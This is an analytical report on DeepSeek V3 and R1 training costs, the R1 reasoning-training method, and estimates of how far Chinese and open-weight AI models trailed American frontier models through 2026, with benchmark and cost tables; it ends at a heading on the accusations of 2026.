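V3 was far ahead of GPT-4o and Claude in mathematics but behind Claude on real software problems, and it answered fewer factual questions correctly than either. Part of its strength in mathematics came from training on answers from an early internal version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. In a test on an older DeepSeek model, adding such answers to the training data raised the MATH-500 score from 74.6 to 83.2 percent.

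R1 and o1 performed almost equally well. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* counted 11 benchmarks with scores for both models, and o1 scored higher on six. Two of the 11 are different ways of scoring Codeforces, so if Codeforces is counted once, each model won five of ten. Epoch still expected o1 to be slightly better overall, since developers tend to publish results that flatter their own models. Four days after R1's release, it tied for first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in Arena's style-corrected ranking, which is based on user votes.

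On the ECI, V3 scores 133.1, between the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out six and two months before it. R1 scores 139.7, three points below the full version of o1, which came out only 34 days before R1. The 4.3-month lag on matched benchmarks is measured from o1-preview, which had demonstrated the method in September.

The early R1 model also provides rare evidence of how long a Chinese developer holds a model before release. DeepSeek had the early model by December 26 at the latest, 25 days before it released R1. The development gap, counted from OpenAI's precursor to o1, was at most about 13 months and probably much shorter.

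### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. A later version of the R1 paper reported the cost of turning V3 into R1.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
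| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental first version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

DeepSeek's reported cost for V3 fits the model's size, though some observers suspected it was understated. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch calculated that the chips would have had to run at about 23 percent of their peak speed to do this much computation in the reported hours. That rate is mediocre, so if anything the run was more expensive than necessary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used separate formulas and estimated 2.5 million chip-hours, about a tenth below DeepSeek's figure.

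People misunderstood what the published cost covered. DeepSeek stated that it excluded earlier research and trial runs. As a rental price for one training run, it also excluded salaries and the cost of owning chips used for other work. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, but press reports said it had 50,000 of the same generation, worth around $1 billion. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that chip count. Epoch AI found that final training runs use less than half of the research and development compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek was similar, its research and development compute cost more than twice the published figure.

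In a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so V3 was several times cheaper than an American model of similar ability. This is fairer than comparing V3's $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend, which sets one training run against whole companies' budgets.

ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* made a similar mistake about the later figures, treating them as confirming DeepSeek's claims of low costs. But the $294,000 for R1 covers only the last stages of training, which depended on a base model that had cost 19 times as much.

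### How R1 learned to reason

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek took the pretrained V3 and gave it mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem and earned rewards for correct results in the required format. The training method then compared each answer's reward with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

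If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones and less likely to produce answers like the wrong ones. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. DeepSeek then trained R1 with similar methods, adding examples of readable reasoning because R1-Zero had often mixed languages.

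If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, they get equal rewards and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works best on a base model that already solves some of the problems. Epoch thought that most of the difficulty in making R1 was in building V3.

The first version of the R1 paper gave no cost, so Epoch estimated one. It assumed that DeepSeek had used 1,024 problems and 64 answers per problem at each step, as in an earlier project, and arrived at about $1 million for all of R1's additional training. DeepSeek later disclosed that it had used 32 problems and 16 answers per problem. Over all of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek used about a hundred times fewer answers than Epoch had assumed, yet the estimate for R1 was only about three times too high. DeepSeek's chips must have worked much less efficiently in this stage than Epoch thought, or the answers must have been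 much longer, which partly offset the error in the number of answers.

The error matters little for R1's total training compute, which Epoch AI put at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, because V3's pretraining accounts for most of it. The comparison with o1 is weaker because Epoch's figure for o1, 4 × 10^25 FLOP, is speculative. Epoch assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little compute.

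If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, a tenfold gap in compute would normally imply a lag of about eight months, plus the month between the two releases. R1's actual lag on matched benchmarks was only 4.3 months. Even if the o1 compute estimate is three times too high, the expected total is still a little over five months. DeepSeek probably gained more from reasoning training than the general rate of algorithmic progress would suggest.

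### Had the lead disappeared?

Some readers concluded that China had caught up. *Anthropic CEO*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argued that Chinese open models had matched American closed ones and might soon take the lead. The strongest evidence for this view is R1's lead over models from companies other than OpenAI. On the ECI, R1 was ahead of every public model from Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI for five weeks, until Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

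R1's price and presentation also made the gap look smaller than it was. R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. Epoch attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin rather than to a more efficient model. Users could also see R1's full reasoning, which OpenAI kept hidden. Amodei suspected this was a main reason for the attention R1 received.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that V3 fit the existing trend of falling costs. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost three to four times less by January 2025. He judged V3 to be somewhat worse than those models, which he counted as another factor of two in cost. A developer keeping to the trend would then have spent about eight times less on a model like V3 than the American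 labs spent on theirs.

By this argument, V3 would have beaten the trend only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost more than about $45 million (eight times $5.6 million). Amodei did not give Sonnet's exact cost, so outsiders can't check whether it did. Epoch's speculative estimate of Sonnet's training compute is about eight times V3's, which supports his conclusion that V3's cost was roughly on trend.

Amodei's estimate of the lag is less secure. He wrote that V3 came close to "US models 7-10 months older", but he counted from when Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not from its release six months before V3. According to the Hugging Face post, however, the Claude model known for being better at coding was the October version, only two months older than V3. DeepSeek's own table does show the October version well ahead of V3 on SWE-bench Verified. The choice of version matters because V3 had passed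 the June version on the ECI but not the October one. Amodei also had an interest in the answer because he competed with DeepSeek and supported stricter limits on chip exports to China.

Epoch's analysis, published the same month, estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind in the efficiency of its methods. Amodei's numbers give the same lag, since a factor of two is six months of progress when costs fall fourfold a year.

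Amodei explained R1 separately, saying that reasoning training was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and that any company with a strong base model could afford that. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as companies spent more.

DeepSeek's later figures fit this account well. Turning V3 into R1 cost about 5 percent as much as training V3 and added 6.6 ECI points, nearly six months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. American companies were copying OpenAI at the same time. Anthropic's first reasoning model came out 5.4 months after o1-preview, a month later than R1. DeepSeek's speed in following OpenAI is therefore better evidence of how easy the method was to copy than of anything specific to China.

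Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) proposed another cause, arguing that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. Amodei replied that DeepSeek had plenty of chips and that the controls had not been the main reason for its innovations. The two releases can't settle this, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited access to American chips.

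### What the next Chinese models showed

If the lead had disappeared, the next Chinese releases should have kept pace with the American ones. The table lists each Chinese model that set a national record on the ECI, from just before V3 to the first model that passed o3. It uses Epoch AI's scores and trend line from September 2026.

| Released | Model | ECI | Points behind best US model | Months behind trend line |
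|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 19, 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 129.1 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Dec 26, 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | 133.1 | 9.6 | 7.0 |
| Jan 20, 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| May 28, 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (update) | 142.0 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Jul 25, 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Sep 29, 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 145.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Nov 6, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
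| Dec 1, 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 146.5 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Jan 27, 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

R1 cut the lag from seven months to just over two, but by the end of 2025 the lag had returned to about seven. Noise in the scores is unlikely to explain the increase. R1 was 4.3 months behind the trend line at the bottom of its score's uncertainty range, while V3.2 was 5.8 months behind at the top of its range.

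OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 7.3 points above R1. No Chinese model scored higher than o3 that year, although Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2 came within a point of it on the revised scores. Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, 9.4 months after o3's release.

The lag was also smallest near R1's release on Ihle's public and private benchmarks. But on the Artificial Analysis index, some Chinese models in 2026 came closer to the frontier than R1 had. The lag therefore reached a low point with R1 on broad measures of ability, though not on every test.

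The later scores are evidence against the claim that China had caught up for good, and they support Amodei's prediction that the crossover would be brief. His estimate for V3 was a better guide to the following year than R1's near tie with o1. That success was partly luck, because the trend line that V3 trailed by seven months was for reasoning models. V3 was two and a half months behind the trend for models without reasoning training, a much smaller gap than Amodei suggested.

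### Why a new training method shortens lags

A new training method temporarily makes differences in budget matter less. Suppose a leader can spend $100 million on training and a follower $10 million. If the best reasoning training so far cost $1 million, both can afford to match it, and the lag depends mostly on how quickly the follower learns that the method works and builds its own version. Once the leader spends its full $100 million on reasoning training, the follower can spend only a tenth as much, and compute matters again.

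The lag can therefore widen again even if the follower makes no mistakes. American labs kept training larger reasoning models after R1, and R1's lag behind the trend line grew from 2.2 to 6.4 months before DeepSeek released the update in May.

Between V3 and R1, the lag shrank by almost five months in 25 days. Extrapolating from those two models alone would have put Chinese developers level with the frontier by about the start of February 2025. The average release-day lag for all nine models in the table is 5.7 months, and leaving out R1 raises it only to 6.2.

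The gap in points can mislead in the same way. Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025 came within 2.7 points of the best American model, closer than R1 had. GPT-5 came out 13 days later and nearly doubled the gap. A comparison made on the day of a follower's release favors the follower most when the leader is about to release a better model, so analysts need to wait for the leader's next model before concluding that the lag has changed.

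## Open-weight and Chinese models since DeepSeek R1

By January 2026, a year after R1, the best Chinese model was again about seven months behind the American trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the gap held steady through the spring. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored almost eight points higher on the index than Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. By late April 2026, both countries had stronger models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost eight points higher than Kimi K2.6.

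Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight developers are nevertheless catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They find that this time halved with each era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, but Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, their first model of the agent era, after 4.8 months. The halving depends on starting the agent era with Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and scored higher on their tests, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed it six months after its release.

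The leading closed labs also sped up, releasing a new model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era, by Cloutier and colleagues' count. At those rates, a lag of 8.5 months in the reasoning era was about two releases, and a lag of 4.8 months in the agent era is almost three. A follower can therefore be fewer months behind but more releases behind.

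### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far and almost three times the size of Moonshot's earlier K2 models. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Many of the margins were small. Handyai's *Model Drop* reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 84.6 for Fable 5 and 88.8 for Sol. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Kimi K3 scored 67.5, behind both. Moonshot itself ranked Kimi K3 behind Fable 5 and Sol overall, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware.

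Kimi K3's most publicized result came from Arena's ranking for front-end code, where people vote on web pages that models built. The Decoder reported a rating of 1,679, against 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for Sol, and noted that no Chinese model had led this ranking before. A 48-point lead means voters would prefer Kimi K3's page to Fable 5's about 57 percent of the time.

Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third on its Intelligence Index, with 57 points. That was 13 more than Kimi K2.6 and six more than GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. Kimi K3 came first on a test of automating office software and second, behind Fable 5, on the long office projects of AA-Briefcase. On a knowledge test, it answered more questions correctly than Kimi K2.6 but had a higher hallucination rate, at 51 percent compared with 39 percent for Kimi K2.6.

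Kimi K3 solved about 39 percent of the problems in FrontierMath's most difficult tier, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 percent, according to The Decoder. It was also well behind in hacking.

### The claim that China had caught up

On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably the model worked. A day later, Axios wrote that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." It cited the front-end result and Arena's general text ranking, where Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8 and cost 40 percent less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag,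 according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

Investors reacted less strongly to Kimi K3 than they had to R1. The Nasdaq Composite fell 1.4 percent on the Friday after the launch, during a selloff that had already begun, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi replied that Axios had inferred the end of the American lead from Arena alone. thezvi put the overall lag at at least four months, with a best guess of six. Kimi K3 seemed solidly behind Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, so the lag had to be at least three months. thezvi also cited the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of about eight months, based mainly on the quality of Kimi K3's pretraining. The model's post-training was closer to the frontier, which thezvi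 attributed partly to distillation, meaning training on a stronger model's outputs.

thezvi listed ten earlier releases since R1 that had prompted, or could have prompted, similar claims, but accepted that the lag was the shortest so far.

The best evidence that China had caught up comes from Cloutier and colleagues, whose combined score for agent tasks put Kimi K3 above Fable 5. Even so, they preferred Fable 5 for their own daily work, partly because of Anthropic's software around the model and partly because developers can train toward public benchmarks. Their preference and Moonshot's own ranking make it hard to defend the claim that China had caught up in general, though it had in front-end coding and some kinds of office work.

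### Why two indexes gave different lags

scaling01 put Kimi K3 about one and a half months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The two countries' trend lines were also further apart on the ECI, at 6.1 months against 2.9.

The two indexes contain different tasks. Agent tasks and short coding problems, Kimi K3's strengths, made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index at the time. scaling01 calls the result a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability. scaling01 estimated an ECI score by combining early results from Epoch AI with Moonshot's own. These results covered competition and research mathematics, science questions, factual recall, chess puzzles and two tests of agents.

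scaling01 also worked out how scores on one index usually translate into scores on the other. A model with Kimi K3's Artificial Analysis score would typically have an ECI of 158.3, but the direct estimate was 155.5. The missing 2.8 points equal a little over two months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Kimi K3's unusual strength on the tasks Artificial Analysis favors therefore explains perhaps half of the difference between the two lags. The rest comes from how the two indexes space the American models.

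The ECI estimate has its own bias, because the tests behind it included research mathematics but no ordinary software engineering. It is also imprecise, with a 90 percent range of 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's May scores, the top of that range would match GPT-5.5, then under three months old, and the bottom would match GPT-5.2, then seven months old. The evidence that Kimi K3 trails the frontier is stronger than the evidence for any particular lag in months.

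Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in points. scaling01 gives Fable 5, the best public model, an ECI of 160, which put Kimi K3 about 4.5 points behind, compared with almost eight for Kimi K2.6 in April. But thezvi notes that Kimi K3 was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. The gap shrank mainly because the highest American score had barely risen since GPT-5.5 Pro.

### The forecast for matching Mythos Preview

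scaling01's forecast that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's estimated ECI of 161 in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, used the trend for China as a whole. The trends for single labs gave earlier dates, December 23, 2026 for Moonshot (8.6 months) and December 31 for Z.ai (8.8 months). A country's best model can't be worse than the best model of one of its own labs, so if the trends for the labs are right, the national forecast is too late.

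On some measures, Moonshot has already beaten scaling01's forecast. It published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, which was 6.9 months after Mythos Preview launched and three days before scaling01's 90 percent range for the company began. Kimi K3.1 Pro equals Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index and is comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in hacking.

The forecast was for the ECI, however, and Kimi K3 looked several months closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI. If Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same strengths and weaknesses, it could still score below 161 on the ECI, and the single-lab forecasts could turn out about right. The 11-month forecast looks too pessimistic about Chinese progress.

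### September to December 2026

In early October, China Daily called the 3 percent gap between DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and the best American model the lowest on record. Two months later, V4.1 Flash was outside the top twenty on the Artificial Analysis index, and no Chinese model was in the top ten, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). In January, three Chinese models had been in the top ten, and the best trailed the leader by four points. By December 8, the gap was 18 points, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, at 47.

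Much of that increase came from the new version of the index that Artificial Analysis introduced on October 27, which widened the gap from 3 points to 12 before any model had improved. Four complex agent tasks make up 55 percent of the new version. The old version was also mostly agent and coding tasks, so the wider gap probably has more to do with the length and difficulty of the tasks than with their subject. On a test of independent scientific research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent and V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent. The gap was smaller on real software engineering, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46 percent and V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent.

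The gap grew from 12 to 18 points on the same version, so the increase reflects new models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models on November 17, and Google followed with Gemini 4 Neon a day later. The best American score rose by seven points in six weeks, while the best Chinese score rose by one. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 gained ten points over GLM-5.3 but reached only 42. Cheaper American models such as GPT-6.2 Sol, with 57 points, also scored higher than every Chinese model.

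If the American frontier kept rising by seven points every six weeks, it would take about three and a half months to gain 18 points, close to the 93-day lag that Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3. But those six weeks included several large releases, and at a slower pace the same 18 points would mean a longer lag.

News reports in November suggested that the lag would grow further. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. The same person said GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later because of a US rule that took effect on November 19 and restricts Chinese companies' access to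 advanced American chips in foreign data centers. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the lag could reach up to nine months. This is a possible future lag, not a measurement of the lag in November. A six-month average lag could reach nine months if the time between Moonshot's releases doubled from six months to twelve, because the average lag exceeds the release-day lag by half the time between releases. Other Chinese developers could prevent this by releasing strong models in between.

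### Openness and nationality

Because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, their lag could come from either their openness or their country of origin. Comparisons with American open-weight models and Chinese closed models help separate the two.

OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, two days before GPT-5. It scores 140.8 in Epoch AI's data, more than nine points below GPT-5. OpenAI's closed o1 had passed that level 7.6 months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, an open-weight model from July 2025, scores 145.8 and was 3.3 months behind, measured the same way. The uncertainty ranges of the two open-weight models overlap, but the American model was probably further from the frontier.

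OpenAI evidently could have released the weights of a better model, since it had GPT-5 ready. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 13 times as much training compute as gpt-oss-120b. The gap between those two models therefore reflects OpenAI's choice of which weights to release, while the gap between Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 depends more on what Alibaba could build.

Publishing the weights doesn't seem to be what holds Chinese models back, since Chinese developers did no better with closed models. On April 20, 2026, Alibaba released a closed preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 150.2. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released the same day, scored slightly higher at 151.6.

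Grouping developers by nationality is also imprecise, because the American lead in the summer of 2026 belonged mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI. In July, scaling01 found Google behind the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index, though Google was back ahead of all of them by December. On the ECI, thezvi placed Kimi K3 ahead of Google, Meta and SpaceX, although Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about a point above Kimi K3's estimate in Epoch AI's May scores.

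### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

| Date | Source and measure | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Epoch AI, separate benchmarks | open vs. closed | 5–22 |
| Jan 2025 | Ihle, matched benchmark scores | DeepSeek R1 vs. o1-preview | 4.3 |
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI, ECI | open-weight vs. closed, average | 3.5 |
| Dec 2025 | Epoch AI, ECI | China vs. US, average since 2023 | 7 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI, ECI | open-weight vs. closed, average since January | 4 |
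| May 2026 | CAISI, nine benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro vs. US frontier | 8 |
| May 2026 | Ihle, public benchmarks | open-weight vs. closed | 4–6 |
| May 2026 | Ihle, private benchmarks | open-weight vs. closed | 8–10 |
| Jun 2026 | yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | open-weight vs. closed | 2–3.5 |
| Jul 2026 | CAISI, revised set of benchmarks | GLM-5.2 vs. US frontier | 6 |
| Jul 2026 | AISI, hacking | open-weight vs. closed | 4–7 |
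| Jul 2026 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 vs. US frontier | 1.2–1.6 |
| Jul 2026 | scaling01, estimated ECI | Kimi K3 vs. US frontier | 4.4–5.3 |
| Aug 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues, agent benchmarks | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 vs. first closed models of the era | 4.8–6 |
| Oct 2026 | Epoch AI, hacking | open-weight vs. closed | 6–7 |
| Dec 2026 | Raschka, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro vs. closed | 3.1 |
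| Dec 2026 | AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro vs. Claude Mythos 5 | 5 |

Estimates from the same month differ almost entirely because of method. The May 2026 estimates range from four to ten months, depending on the benchmarks and the rule for when a follower has caught up. The two July estimates for Kimi K3 describe the same model on the same date, so they differ by more than three months because of the choice of index. Epoch AI's estimates of seven months for China and four for open-weight models also differ mostly because of the matching rule and the period covered.

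Only repeated use of the same measurement can show how the lag has changed. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and its December result fits the newer range. On the ECI, the lag grew from its low point with R1 to about seven months by January 2026, held steady until April, and shortened somewhat with Kimi K3. CAISI's estimate also fell, from eight months to six, but the agency had changed its tests.

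The lag therefore grew during 2025 and shrank by perhaps one or two months between the spring and summer of 2026. The Artificial Analysis scores suggest it began growing again in November, but six weeks of releases are too few to establish a trend.

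## What it costs to catch up

Matching an existing AI model usually costs much less than building the first one of its kind. Chips of a given speed get cheaper, and Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms and data cut the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. A follower also knows that the capability is possible, so it spends less on research that fails. It can also train on the outputs of the model it wants to match, a technique called distillation.

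### The cost of matching GPT-4

Developers of open-weight models often publish enough detail for outsiders to estimate training costs. DeepSeek spent $5.6 million to train V3 with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or $1.7 million per 10^24 FLOP. The table applies that rate to four models, so their estimated costs differ only because of their training compute. Cloutier and colleagues report that Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, from which its compute can be calculated with the usual formula.

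| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at DeepSeek's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | $34 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $64 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $13 million |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.6 million |

All three later models score above GPT-4 on the ECI. V3 came 21 months after GPT-4 and used a sixth of the compute, which is a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. That is slower than Epoch's sixfold rate, partly because V3 also scores seven points higher than GPT-4. If the sixfold rate held, a model only as good as GPT-4 would have cost about $1.4 million by the end of 2024.

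Real costs probably fell faster than the table suggests, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on older chips that did less computation per dollar. But the figures leave out the cost of experiments. Waiting also doesn't guarantee savings. Llama 3.1-405B came out 16 months after GPT-4, and Meta used almost twice as much compute to train it.

Customers pay a separate price each time they use a model, and competition can lower that price even if training gets no cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. If the price of GPT-4-level performance fell at that rate, it dropped roughly 18- to 60-fold in the 21 months before V3.

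Prices per token can exaggerate the savings. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, but newer models often write far more tokens before answering. The investor Tunguz describes a model with 35 billion parameters that used 993 tokens to produce a six-word answer. *The Price of Progress* avoids this problem by comparing the cost of running whole benchmarks.

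### Frontier performance on a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card priced under $2,500, performed as well as frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

The card's memory limits the size of the model because it has to hold the weights, the text the model is working on and some overhead. Epoch calculated that about 40 billion parameters would fit if users compressed the weights to roughly four bits each. It then fitted one trend line to the best models below that size and another to the best models of any size, and averaged the distance between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA-Diamond and 12.4 on Arena.

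Epoch warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks. The calculation also assumes texts of only 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which takes more than twice as much working memory and leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

The lag seems to have shortened slightly since then, at least on the Artificial Analysis index. Tunguz reports that Qwen3.8-27B, small enough for the same gaming card, scored 52 on the index, one point above GLM-5.2 from two months earlier. GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, so the small model was about five and a half months behind GPT-5.4. This compares single models rather than trend lines, so the drop from 6.3 months may mean little.

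*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The laptop's maximum memory did not change, and its memory speed grew by only about half, so almost all of the gain came from better models and stronger compression. But the scores come from uncompressed models on servers, and by the article's estimate, ordinary compression lowers them by one to three points.

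Models that run on phones are further behind. Tunguz wrote in 2026 that Google's Gemma 4 E4B could match GPT-4o on a phone 23 months after GPT-4o's release, with 1/450 as many parameters. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4o's size, so the parameter ratio is based on a guess, and the comparison uses only HumanEval, an old coding test.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

These falling costs help every developer, including the leader. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore asked whether labs with a tenth of the frontier labs' compute had any advantage over them. The possible advantages it considered were inventing better methods, copying them, and training on a rival's outputs.

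A shortage of compute can push a lab to invent. DeepSeek developed a more memory-efficient model design and the training method behind R1, and a lab with small training runs loses less money when a risky idea fails. But a lab with more compute can test more new ideas at larger scale. Frontier labs also pay junior researchers more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and concludes that labs with more compute probably have an advantage in inventing.

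Copying can be quick once a lab knows that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The team's model, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, and used about half as much compute by Epoch's rough estimate. Reasoning models also spread quickly. Epoch's author had heard that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's method within about two weeks of o1's announcement, although Anthropic's first reasoning model took more than five months to come out.

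Even a lab that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Z.ai still pay for many experiments, which suggests that copying saves them only part of the research. Frontier labs can also copy from smaller labs, most easily when the smaller labs publish their models and methods. Epoch doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap.

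Distillation looks more promising. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1. Epoch estimates that the examples contained around 4 billion tokens, which would cost less than $9,000 at the $2.20 per million tokens that DeepSeek charged for R1's output.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
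| Distilled Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of its score on the harder AIME. Epoch found that the pretraining compute saved by distillation also depended on the test. The saving was several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH, so a developer could make it look large or small by choosing the test.

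Evidence from many tests suggests smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than the models it distilled them from, yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. Epoch concludes that distillation probably reduces a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

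Training on a stronger model's answers also doesn't help every model equally. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions from American models. It scored 52 to 55 percent on grade-school mathematics, compared with 3 percent after training on questions and final answers alone. On the harder MATH problems, the solutions raised its score only from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent. A follower therefore needs a strong base model. For broad reasoning skills, it probably also needs its own reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error.

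### The accusations of 2026

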